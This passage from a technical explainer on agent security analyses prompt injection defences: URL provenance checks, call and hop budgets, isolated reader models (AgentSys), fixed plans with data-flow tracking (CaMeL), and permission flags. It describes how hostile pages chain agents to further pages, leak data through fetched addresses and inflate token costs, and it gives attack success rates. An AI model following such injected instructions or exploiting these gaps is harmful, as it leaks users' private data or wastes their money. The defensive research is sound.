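OpenAI's check, described earlier, tests whether OpenAI's crawler has already found an exact address on the public web, regardless of how the agent came across it. If the crawler hasn't found it, OpenAI may warn the user that the link is unverified and could contain information from the conversation. The user can then decide whether to open it.

OpenAI calls this check Safe Url and also applies it to page visits in its Atlas browser and to searches and page visits in its Deep Research agent. OpenAI says the warning can show the user the information that would be sent.

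This blocks an address that the model has just made up to carry private data, because the crawler can't have seen it. It would also interfere with an attack like Paul's if the attacker had only recently created the pages or had hidden them from the crawler. A URL provenance rule that accepts links from fetched pages would let the agent open such pages at once.

But an attacker can publish pages early and wait for the crawler to visit them. The agent can then leak data through its choice of which public pages to fetch, as the section on leaks explained. The check doesn't limit the length of a chain either. If the crawler has already visited pages A and B, the agent can go from A to B without a warning, however many hops separate them from the user's page.

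An address being in the index also doesn't guarantee what the page will contain when the agent opens it. A server might show the crawler an ordinary article and later send the agent a payload from the same address. OpenAI promises only to prevent the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself, explicitly not that the page's content will be trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

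According to Embrace The Red, addresses the user typed seem to be exempt from the check for the rest of the chat, and each team at OpenAI has to remember to use the check in its own product.

The two kinds of rule wrongly block different pages. A provenance rule blocks a well-known public page if Claude remembers its address from training but hasn't seen it in the conversation. OpenAI's index would probably contain that page, but not a page on a company's internal site, even if the user's colleague had just sent the link. A developer could require an address to pass both checks, but that would block more legitimate pages. If the software asks the user about each blocked page, the protection may also weaken, because OpenAI expects people who see frequent warnings to get used to clicking through them.

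## Do limits on retrieval prevent attacks, and what do they cost?

A call budget reduces the number of pages an agent reads, and with it the chance that one of them is hostile. If each page is hostile with probability q, independently of the others, an agent that reads n pages meets at least one hostile page with probability

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ,

where (1 − q)ⁿ is the probability that every page is harmless. With q = 1%, P is 22% for 25 pages and 63% for 100.

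The 1% is only an illustration. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight pages in every million, which would make P 0.08% for 100 pages, and few of those injections were attacks. But an agent reads the top results for a question, not random pages, and Chang and colleagues showed that an attacker can get hostile text into those results. So q could be far higher for some questions than for others.

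### Why hostile pages are not independent

The formula assumes that pages are independent, but hostile pages tend to be on the same sites. The 9,676 hostile pages in Khodayari and colleagues' crawl belonged to 285 hosts, out of 24.8 million. Suppose that 1% of sites have an injection on every page and the rest have none. An agent that reads five pages on each of five sites then has a 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9% chance of meeting a hostile page, compared with 22% for 25 independent pages. But if it reaches a hostile site, all five pages it reads there are hostile.

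Recursive injection breaks independence in another way. The formula still gives the chance of meeting a first hostile page, because until then no hostile page has influenced the agent's route. After that, the attacker may choose the next page. If the agent follows the attacker's pointer with probability f, the next page is hostile with probability

f + (1 − f)q.

With f = 50% and q = 1%, that is 50.5%. An attacker can try to raise f by making the route easy to follow. In *WebTrap*, the program that writes Liu and colleagues' planted texts receives the remaining route to the next text and includes directions for each click.

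If every hostile page names another, the first leads to an average of f + f² + f³ + … = f/(1 − f) more. That is one more page if f is 50%, and nine if f is 90%. A call budget ends this series when the calls run out, and a hop limit ends it at a fixed distance from the root. For example, if the first hostile page is one hop from a root and the limit is two, only the first term, f, remains. A hop limit mainly shortens the chain after the first hostile page, while a call budget also makes the agent less likely to reach that page.

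### An experiment with call budgets

Rashidi directly tested whether a smaller call budget prevents attacks. The 20 scenarios covered five kinds of harm: leaking calendar data, redirecting email, leaking files, raising someone's permissions and deleting data. Each task called for three tools in sequence, such as one to find a file, one to read it and one to write a note. In each attack trial, only one tool's result contained a payload. An attack succeeded if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in a call to a tool that could do harm.

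Over 460 trials, Rashidi varied the payload's position, the model, the payload's wording and the number of turns. With a budget of five turns, the GPT-4o-mini success rates given earlier break down as follows:

| Injection position | Attack success rate | Succeeded | Met the payload but resisted | Never met the payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 20% | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| 3 | 10% | 2 | 5 | 13 |
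| 4 | 0% | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 0% | 0 | 1 | 19 |

As mentioned earlier, late payloads failed mostly because the agent had finished its three-tool task before reaching them.

Among the trials in which the agent encountered the payload, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 at position 1, 4 of 7 at position 2 and 2 of 7 at position 3. Rashidi suggests that legitimate results build up a context in which a later malicious instruction looks out of place. That may be right, but the samples are too small to show it. Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.18 for the difference between positions 1 and 3. Rashidi also inferred whether an agent had encountered the payload from the number of calls it made. This inference can be wrong when an agent uses the tools out of order, and in five combinations of scenario and position a software bug had kept the payload from reaching the agent.

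No attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 at any position. In nine of the 20 trials at position 1, it called no tools, so it never saw the payload. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and didn't follow the payload's instructions. The zeros at later positions are weaker evidence of resistance, because Haiku made no tool calls in 54 of its 120 trials and only one call in another 48. A deployment that required it to use tools more often would expose it to more payloads.

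Changing the budget made almost no difference to GPT-4o-mini. With budgets of 3, 5 and 7 turns, the attack success rate at position 1 was 60%, 60% and 65%, and the last figure represents one extra success. At positions 2 and 3 it was 20% and 10% with every budget. (An overview diagram in the paper contradicts this by giving 10% for a budget of 3 and stating that this budget blocks the attack. The results table, the abstract and the discussion all support 60%, so the diagram is probably wrong.)

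The wording of the payload mattered more. At position 1, a plain request succeeded in 25% of trials, and a payload that gave the agent a new role succeeded in 75%. Rashidi reports no significant effect of wording, but compared each version only with the original payload, which claimed authority. Comparing the plain request with the new-role payload gives p ≈ 0.004.

The budget had so little effect because the attacks were short. A payload at position d that needs m further calls fits within a budget of B calls if

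d + m ≤ B.

In one successful trial, the agent read an email thread containing the payload and then sent an email to the attacker. The attack took two tool calls, which was within the budget of three. A budget of one would have stopped it, but would also have stopped any task that needs more than one tool call.

A recursive injection usually needs more calls than an injection contained in a single result. If the first result contains only a pointer, and the agent must open two more pages before it sends an email, the attack takes four calls, so a limit of three would stop it. But research tasks need many more than three calls, and a limit high enough for them would also allow this attack.

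Rashidi's result therefore shows that ordinary call budgets don't stop a short attack. It doesn't show what a hop limit would do, because every payload was an instruction to act immediately and no later result contained more of the attacker's text. The samples were also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 60% figure runs from 39% to 78%. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and longer tasks might make the later positions more dangerous.

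These limits also matter for Rashidi's main recommendation, which is to sanitise at least the first tool result because 12 of the 18 successes came from there. In the file-leaking scenarios, the attack succeeded in three of four trials at position 2 and two at position 1. Checking only the first result would also miss the later page that contains the real instructions in a recursive injection.

### Influence spread over linked pages

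A test of hop limits needs hostile pages that lead to one another. *EcoGEO* (Ye, Mao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this with small networks of linked pages that promoted fictional products. Each network had an entry page written like a buying guide, which linked to six pages made to look like an official site, a review, an expert article, a news report, a forum thread and a social media post. None of the pages tried to take over the agent with injected instructions.

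Ye, Mao and colleagues gave an agent using GPT-5.1 shopping questions from two collections, one of 64 and the other of 121. The agent's first search returned nine real Google results with the entry page in fifth place. The researchers then varied how many searches and page reads the agent could make.

| Budget | Recommended the product (64 questions) | Recommended the product (121 questions) | Followed a link in the network (64 questions) | Followed a link in the network (121 questions) |
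|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 searches, 3 pages | 51.6% | 55.4% | 1.6% | 10.7% |
| 5 searches, 5 pages | 67.2% | 71.9% | 9.4% | 19.0% |
| 7 searches, 7 pages | 68.8% | 76.9% | 34.4% | 32.2% |

Here the budget did matter. The result probably differs from Rashidi's because a single payload can redirect an email, while a recommendation becomes more convincing as more pages seem to agree. Even with the smallest budget, the agent recommended the fictional product in over half of the runs.

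In another experiment, the agent always opened the entry page first, with the page's links either kept or removed. Removing the links is similar to setting a hop limit of zero and counting search results as roots. It lowered the recommendation rate from 89.1% to 76.6% on the smaller collection and from 93.4% to 70.2% on the larger one.

The agent could still reach the network by searching, because the test's search tool returned pages from it, which a real search engine might not do. The agent searched for the product slightly more often when the page had no links.

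Some of the links' effect may also occur without the agent following them. When the entry page was a review, the rate on the smaller collection was 75.0% without links and 82.8% with them, although the agent never followed one. The difference is only five questions, and Ye, Mao and colleagues ran no significance tests, so it could be due to chance.

The experiment suggests that blocking links reduces an attacker's influence, but that much of it remains if the agent can keep searching. This result may not fully carry over to recursive injection, because getting a product recommended is a much milder goal than stealing data, and a real hop limit would leave the links visible but block the agent's requests to open them.

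### How many calls research needs

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, measured what an agent loses when its tool calls are limited. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Each budget applied separately to searches and page reads. In the last row, the agent also saw a running count of its remaining calls.

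| Budget for each tool | Accuracy | Searches per question | Page reads per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| 10, with a running count | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

Cutting the budget from 100 calls to 10 lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, and adding a running count made up the loss. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which was about 1.2 points with the budget of 100. But a running count is easy to add, and it lets the agent save its calls for the most promising leads.

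The agent also searched about ten times as often as it opened a page. If each search returned ten results, 14 searches would put 140 titles and short extracts in the context window. With q = 1% for each result, the probability of at least one hostile result would be about 76%, even though the agent had opened only one or two pages. An extract has little room for a payload, but a pointer to another page may fit. A budget that covers only page reads therefore doesn't limit much of the exposure.

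More searches don't always improve accuracy. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a browsing test on Korean topics, doubling the budget from 10 to 20 searches lowered one model's accuracy by 1 percentage point and raised another's by 4 points. Most models searched more on the questions they got wrong than on those they got right, presumably because they kept looking without finding anything useful.

On other tasks, a tight budget lowers accuracy. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4-Flash on questions about networks of linked facts. Accuracy rose sharply as the budget increased from 10 to 30 calls, then levelled off. With 10 calls, the agent ran out before it could answer 118 of the 258 questions in the larger set, compared with 11 when it had 30 calls.

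With a generous budget, the agent used an average of about 13 turns on that set, so a developer who set the budget at the average would have cut off many ordinary tasks. The budget has to be large enough for the longest legitimate tasks, which leaves spare turns that an attacker can use during a short one.

The right limit on calls also depends on the model. *DeepStress* (2026), a test of search agents, allows 100 calls because a lower budget penalises models that search a lot and can change which model performs best. Models that made a similar number of calls on every question reached their final performance early, while GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, at high reasoning effort, improved more gradually. A developer who changes the model should therefore check the budget again.

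None of these tests measured how much a hop limit reduces accuracy, but *EcoGEO* provides indirect evidence. With five searches and five page reads, agents followed a link inside the network in 0% to 19% of runs, depending on the model and the collection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rates, 0% and 1.7%. Refusing links from fetched pages might therefore reduce accuracy only slightly on shopping questions, because agents mostly rely on search. But the measure counts only links to the fictional product's pages, and the loss would probably be much larger for an agent reading a manual split across many linked pages.

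### Attacks that run up the bill

A call budget directly counters attacks that try to waste the victim's money. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes an attacker modifying a tool server to make an agent call the same tool repeatedly and write long outputs. The agent still completes the user's task, so the user sees a correct answer, and filters and monitors rarely flag the attack. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites that study's finding that a query can cost up to 658 times as much.

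Costs can grow faster than the number of calls, because the model usually rereads its whole context window at every step. If each of N calls adds s tokens, the model processes a total of

s + 2s + … + Ns = s · N(N + 1)/2

tokens of retrieved text. With s = 2,500, roughly an average web page, ten calls come to 137,500 tokens and 100 calls to about 12.6 million. Ten times as many calls therefore mean about 92 times as many tokens. Providers often charge less for text the model has processed before, which softens the effect on the bill. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) examines these recurring charges, which an attacker can increase with one long result early in a task.

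Chen and colleagues built a defence that limits tokens as well as calls. Software outside the agent divides the task into parts and gives each part one budget. Before every model call, it reserves enough tokens for the input and the longest output it allows. If the budget can't cover them, the software blocks the call. Otherwise, it returns any unused tokens after the call. Restarting a part or renaming the agent doesn't renew the budget, so the total number of tokens used stays below a fixed cap whatever the agent has read. The defence also limits the size of tool results and checks for repeated calls that make no progress.

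They tested it on simulated customer service tasks with Qwen3.8-Flash. The comparison agent had the same limit on steps but no token budgets. Without an attack, both agents used about 180,000 tokens per task and completed 76% of the tasks. The table gives the results for the strongest version of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens with a step limit only | Tokens with the full defence | Change in task success |
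|---|---|---|---|
| Padding added to up to four tool results | 274,700 | 212,800 | 14 points lower |
| One tool result padded by 512 KiB | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5 points higher |

In the second row, the comparison agent stayed within its step limit while its token use rose to five times the normal level. A developer who wants to control costs therefore needs to limit the text from each call as well as the number of steps. The same limit is needed for the live page Google found, which sends AI readers an endless stream of text in response to a single request.

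The defence saved few tokens in the third row, but the attack had added only about 20% to normal token use. The attack used four false errors, whereas a loop with no limit could run for hundreds of calls, so the test doesn't show how many tokens a budget would save against a loop that long.

Stopping an agent when its budget runs out can also make the user's task fail. Chen and colleagues therefore set aside a second, shared budget that an interrupted part can use to try again, starting from results the software has checked. Without this reserve, the agent completed only 21%, 23% and 31% of tasks under the three attacks, averaged over attack strengths. With it, the rates rose to 58%, 64% and 55%, still below the 76% achieved without an attack. An attacker can therefore still use up the budget and leave the user without an answer, even if they can't run up the bill.

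## What protects the user once a hostile instruction has been read?

Suppose the visible request in the kettle review gets past the sanitiser and page B is within the hop limit. The attacker's real instructions are now in the agent's context window. What happens next depends on whether the model follows them and, if it does, what the surrounding software allows it to do.

### Models trained to ignore injected instructions

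AI companies train their models to treat instructions in tool results as information. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that writes injections, so that they learn to resist them and still finish the user's task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in tests based on GPT-Red, up from 96.23%. Since OpenAI also trained the model with this kind of attacker, tests by outsiders are more informative.

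The largest recent test was a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, mostly from 2025, and that 8,648 attempts worked. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

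Competitors could watch the agent's responses and revise their payloads. They also saw the conversation in advance and knew which tool call they had to cause, information that real attackers usually lack. But each payload had to fit in one place in one document, so nobody could build a chain of pages.

Gray Swan turned successful attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, and companies now cite it when they release a model. The table compares results from that benchmark with some from other tests.

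| Model | Test | Did the attacker adapt? | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, run for OpenAI | No | Not given | 8.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | No | Not given | 27.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, in Anthropic's report | Probably not | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | Probably not | Not given | 20.0% within 15 |
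| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | Yes | 7.03%, or 2.09% with extra safeguards | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Not given | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200, or 57.1% with extra safeguards |

The figures in Anthropic's report come from *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026), and those for Opus 4.8 and 4.6 come from two VentureBeat articles. GPT-5.6 Sol's two rates differ by seven percentage points, so the two companies evidently didn't run identical tests. Their results therefore don't establish that Astra is four times as easy to attack as Opus 5.

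Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In coding and computer use, however, it refused malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic tested. A model that resists injected instructions may therefore still help a user who asks for something harmful.

Models have become better at resisting injected instructions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), on an earlier competition, found that most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within ten queries. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. But these tests count harmful actions, and the first step of a recursive injection is only a request to open another page. A model that would refuse to send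 a user's passwords to a stranger may well open a page called "full test results".

### Why a low rate can still matter

An attacker can usually try more than once. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate per attempt and n is the number of attempts. This is the same formula given earlier for the chance of meeting a hostile page. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures that can be compared with the formula's predictions.

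| Attempts | Measured | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The measured rate climbs more slowly, probably because the scenarios differ. If scenario i has its own success rate pᵢ, the average over m scenarios is

P(n) = (1/m) · Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

Attacks succeed within a few attempts in easy scenarios, but hard ones may resist hundreds, so the success rate levels off as attempts increase. That helps a user in a hard scenario, but an attacker who can choose where to attack will look for an easy one.

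An attacker can also spread attempts over many people. If 10,000 agents read a hostile page and each has a 0.2% chance of following its instructions, the attacker can expect about 20 successes, and the failures do the attacker almost no harm. In the competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

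The rate also depends heavily on which attacks the test includes, so a developer can't treat any of these figures as the chance that their own agent will fail. Claude Opus 4.5 followed 0.5% of all the attempts in the competition, 2.5% of the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues replayed from a selection that had worked on at least one model, and 4.7% of the "very strong" attacks in the benchmark that The Decoder describes. The 44 replayed attacks that had originally worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

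### Reading a page in isolation

If the model may obey what it reads, a developer can have one model do the reading and another make the decisions. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, build an agent this way. The main agent never sees a tool's raw output. A temporary worker reads it and returns only the requested values:

1. Before calling a tool, the main agent lists the fields it wants back and the type of each one, such as a number or a piece of text.
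2. The tool runs, and a new worker receives the output, the list of fields and a record of the tool calls so far. It doesn't receive the user's question or the main agent's conversation.
3. The worker fills in the fields. If it needs more information it can call tools too, and each of those calls gets a worker of its own.
4. If a worker tries to do something with side effects, such as sending a message or changing a file, a model called the validator compares the call with the user's question and the record of earlier calls. The validator doesn't see any tool output, so a page can't address it directly.
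5. If the validator refuses, another model deletes whatever looks like an instruction from the tool output, and the worker starts again. The number of retries has a fixed limit.
6. The main agent accepts the result if it is valid JSON, a standard format for structured data. The worker's context window is then discarded.

Wen and colleagues justify this design by arguing that an injected instruction normally stays in the context window, so the agent rereads it before every decision. In tasks with four tool calls, attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded 60.5% of the time when the payload arrived in the first round, 15.4% in the second and 5.9% in the third. Rashidi found a similar decline. Rereading may explain part of this decline, but an early payload also leaves the agent more calls in which to carry out the attack.

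The system was tested with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. The table also includes three other designs, Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions; DRIFT, which makes a plan and has a validator approve departures from it; and CaMeL, which fixes the plan completely and is explained in the next part.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate | Tokens used |
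|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 30.7% | 0.82 million |
| Progent | 63.4% | 7.2% | 2.60 million |
| DRIFT | 58.5% | 1.3% | 2.37 million |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0% | 6.09 million |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.8% | 3.25 million |

AgentSys let through about five of the 629 attacks and used four times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. Without attacks, the two agents' performance differed by less than one task in 97, which Wen and colleagues describe as a slight improvement for AgentSys. Under attack, AgentSys completed 52.9% of the users' tasks, compared with 48.3% for the unprotected agent. On a second benchmark, ASB, 4.25% of attacks against AgentSys succeeded.

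Wen and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. With isolation alone, the attack success rate was 2.2% and the agent completed 56.1% of its tasks. With only the validator and the cleaning model, the attack success rate was 8.6%. Cleaning every tool result, including those the validator had not flagged, lowered the rate to 0.2%, but the agent then completed only 50.9% of its tasks. This is a strong reason to use isolation first and save aggressive cleaning for suspicious cases.

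### Which chains isolation breaks

Suppose the main agent asks for one field about page A, `easy_to_descale`, which can be true or false. That field can't carry the sentence telling AI systems to read page B, so the main agent receives no mention of page B and the chain can't continue there.

The attacker can still get the worker to report the wrong value. Isolation protects the agent's later decisions from instructions on the page, but it can't ensure that the page's information is true.

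The worker might also follow the request itself. In AgentSys, the validator checks only workers' calls with side effects, and opening a web page looks like reading. A worker that has read page A could therefore open page B without a check, and its sub-worker could open page C. The text would stay out of the main agent's context window, but the requests would still go out. The worker doesn't know the user's question, but the record of earlier calls includes their arguments, which may contain private information. If the worker can also search the user's files, which is also reading, it could collect more. Wen and colleagues don't report this attack; it is inferred from the design. A developer could prevent it by classifying web requests as calls with side effects, or by giving workers no tools.

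Text fields let more through. If the main agent asks for a `summary`, the worker can write that the full results are on page B and that the reader should open it first. That sentence then enters the main agent's context window, and the validator doesn't check the main agent's own calls. The final check also accepts any valid JSON, even if it contains a field the main agent never asked for.

Wen and colleagues tried to exploit this. They planted an instruction to append an extra field containing the payload, and the attack success rate rose from 0.78% to 1.43%. When a program refined the payloads over several rounds, the rate reached 2.06% overall and 6.94% in the banking tasks. These rates are still low, but the tests used one small model and one automated method, and some defences described in earlier sections looked just as strong until someone tried stronger attacks.

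A research agent poses a further difficulty because it often needs the address of the next page, a text field the attacker can fill. The software can at least require a well-formed address and look it up in the table of hops before fetching it. The agent must also settle what to look for before it reads anything, which works for the price of a kettle but much less well for an open question such as what people dislike about the kettle.

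Workers read a lot of text, so a developer may want to use a cheap model for them. Anthropic's latest cheap model, Claude Haiku 5.5, resisted adaptive attacks in coding and computer-use environments about as well as the company's larger models, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mainly in graphical interfaces. A worker's weak resistance to injection matters less if it returns only numbers and has no tools.

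### Fixing the plan before reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which goes further than AgentSys. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes the whole task as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text when the program calls for it.

Suppose that a user types the address of a kettle's product page and asks the agent to email the descaling steps to Anna. The program might look like this:

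```
page  = fetch(address_from_user)
steps = extract(page, "the descaling steps")
anna  = find_contact("Anna")
send_email(to = anna, body = steps)
```

If the product page contains an instruction for AI systems to read page B, the second model may try to follow it, but it can't fetch anything. The planning model has already finished and never sees the page. The program contains one fetch, so the software makes only one, regardless of what is on the page. A recursive injection through instructions therefore fails here even if both models are easy to fool.

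The page can still change the value of `steps`. Anna might receive dangerous advice about vinegar, or a paragraph that tells her own agent to open page B. CaMeL's guarantee covers which actions the agent takes and where data may go, but not whether the text is true.

The plan alone doesn't protect every task. If the user had asked the agent to send a complaint to the address on the product page, the attacker could supply the recipient. CaMeL therefore also records the origin of every value. If the software computes a value v from v₁, …, vₙ, then v inherits all their sources:

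S(v) = S(v₁) ∪ … ∪ S(vₙ).

Before each tool call, the software applies a rule to these sources, which doesn't require it to recognise a payload. For `send_email`, the rule might be that the recipient must come from the user or the contact list, so S(to) must be a subset of {user, contacts}. Anna's address passes, but if the address came from the product page, the software blocks the message or asks the user.

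A similar rule could stop a chain that the plan allows. If the user asks the agent to open the first link on the page, the program includes a second fetch, and the attacker can choose the address. But the software records that the address came from the page, so it can block every such fetch, or only those whose address also contains private data.

CaMeL got its perfect score in Wen and colleagues' test while completing fewer than half as many tasks as the unprotected agent and using over seven times as many tokens. Their version relied on GPT-4o-mini, though, and a small model may struggle to write a correct program for data it can't see. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues reported a much smaller loss, with CaMeL completing 77% of AgentDojo tasks compared with 84% without the defence.

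Some tasks don't fit CaMeL's design, however good the planning model is. A user may ask an agent to carry out the jobs on a to-do list, or to investigate a question by following whatever looks promising. In both cases the text the agent reads has to determine the next step, which CaMeL forbids. The planning model can write "open the first five results and extract the price from each", but it can't decide to look into a product recall mentioned in the third result.

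Several other designs relax the plan. IPIGuard, as Wen and colleagues describe it, plans the tool calls in advance but allows some extra read-only calls. This makes research easier, but fetching page B is also a read-only call, so a recursive injection might pass as an ordinary extension of the plan. DRIFT has a model approve departures from the plan, which reintroduces a judgement the model can get wrong. Microsoft's FIDES concentrates on tracking data. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as a deterministic way to prevent indirect injection by controlling the flow of information. AgentSys, from 2026, is the most flexible of these because the main agent can revise its plan after every result, but its protection is supported by measurements rather than a guarantee like CaMeL's.

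### Removing one of three conditions

A developer who can't rebuild an agent around any of these designs may still be able to make data theft impossible. To steal private data, an attacker needs an agent that can read the data, reads text the attacker wrote, and can send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". If any one of the three is missing, an injection can't steal data, even if the model obeys it.

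EchoLeak met all three conditions: Copilot could search confidential documents, it read a stranger's email, and the employee's browser loaded an image. In The Memory Heist, Claude's memory was the private data. The fetch tool met the other two conditions because it brought in the attacker's pages and its requests carried the letters out. A research agent with a fetch tool therefore already meets two conditions, and giving it access to a mailbox or a memory adds the third.

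Permanently removing one condition can make the agent useless for its job. The software can instead reduce the agent's permissions during a task. It keeps two flags, which record whether the agent has read anything untrusted and whether it has read anything private, and uses them to determine what the agent may do next.

| What the agent has read so far | May it open another web page? | May it read private files? |
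|---|---|---|
| Neither | Yes | Yes |
| Untrusted pages only | Yes | No |
| Private files only | Yes, which leads to the last row | Yes |
| Both | No | Yes |

If the agent starts on the web, it may follow page A to page B and page B to page C, and the attacker may control all three, but the agent has no private data to leak and can't fetch any. If it starts with the user's files, it can open page A, but the software blocks any request after that, so page A's pointer to page B has no effect. This works like a hop limit that tightens only when the agent holds private data.

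The flags are easy to lose in the same ways as a hop count, so the software has to pass them to the agent's sub-agents and store them with its saved notes. If the software loads the user's memory at the start of every conversation, the second flag is on before the user has typed anything. The restriction in the last row also has to block images in the answer, link previews and outgoing messages.

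Some useful tasks need both private and public text. To compare a company's contracts with public prices, an agent could collect the prices in one session and return them as numbers to another session that reads the contracts. This isolates the contracts from the public text, and the numbers are safe to pass on because they can't contain an instruction.

The three conditions cover only data theft. An agent with no access to private data can still pay a fake licence fee, as four models did in Zscaler's test, or delete a file. The table needs another column for such actions, and the cautious choice is to block them once the agent has read an untrusted page.

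### Asking the user

Software can also ask the user before it takes a risky step. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to stop and ask, for example before certain purchases or messages. In simulated office tasks, the policy cut the share of runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol did something unintended from 18.8% to 8.0%. For Astra, the share fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and data leaks rose slightly, from 4.3% to 4.5%, which may be chance. OpenAI presents these deliberately confusing tasks as a test of careless behaviour, not of resistance to injections.

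Those figures measure how the model behaves when it has the policy, not whether people read the requests before approving them. Dziemian and colleagues consider it impractical for people to check an agent's tool logs, because the logs are too long and complicated, and OpenAI expects frequent warnings to make people click through out of habit. Requests would also be hard to judge in a recursive injection, because a user who asked about a kettle has no obvious reason to refuse a request to open a page of test results. A question that shows the data about to be sent, such as "Send your home city to this site?", gives the user much more information to decide with, but the software can only ask it if it has tracked where the data came from.
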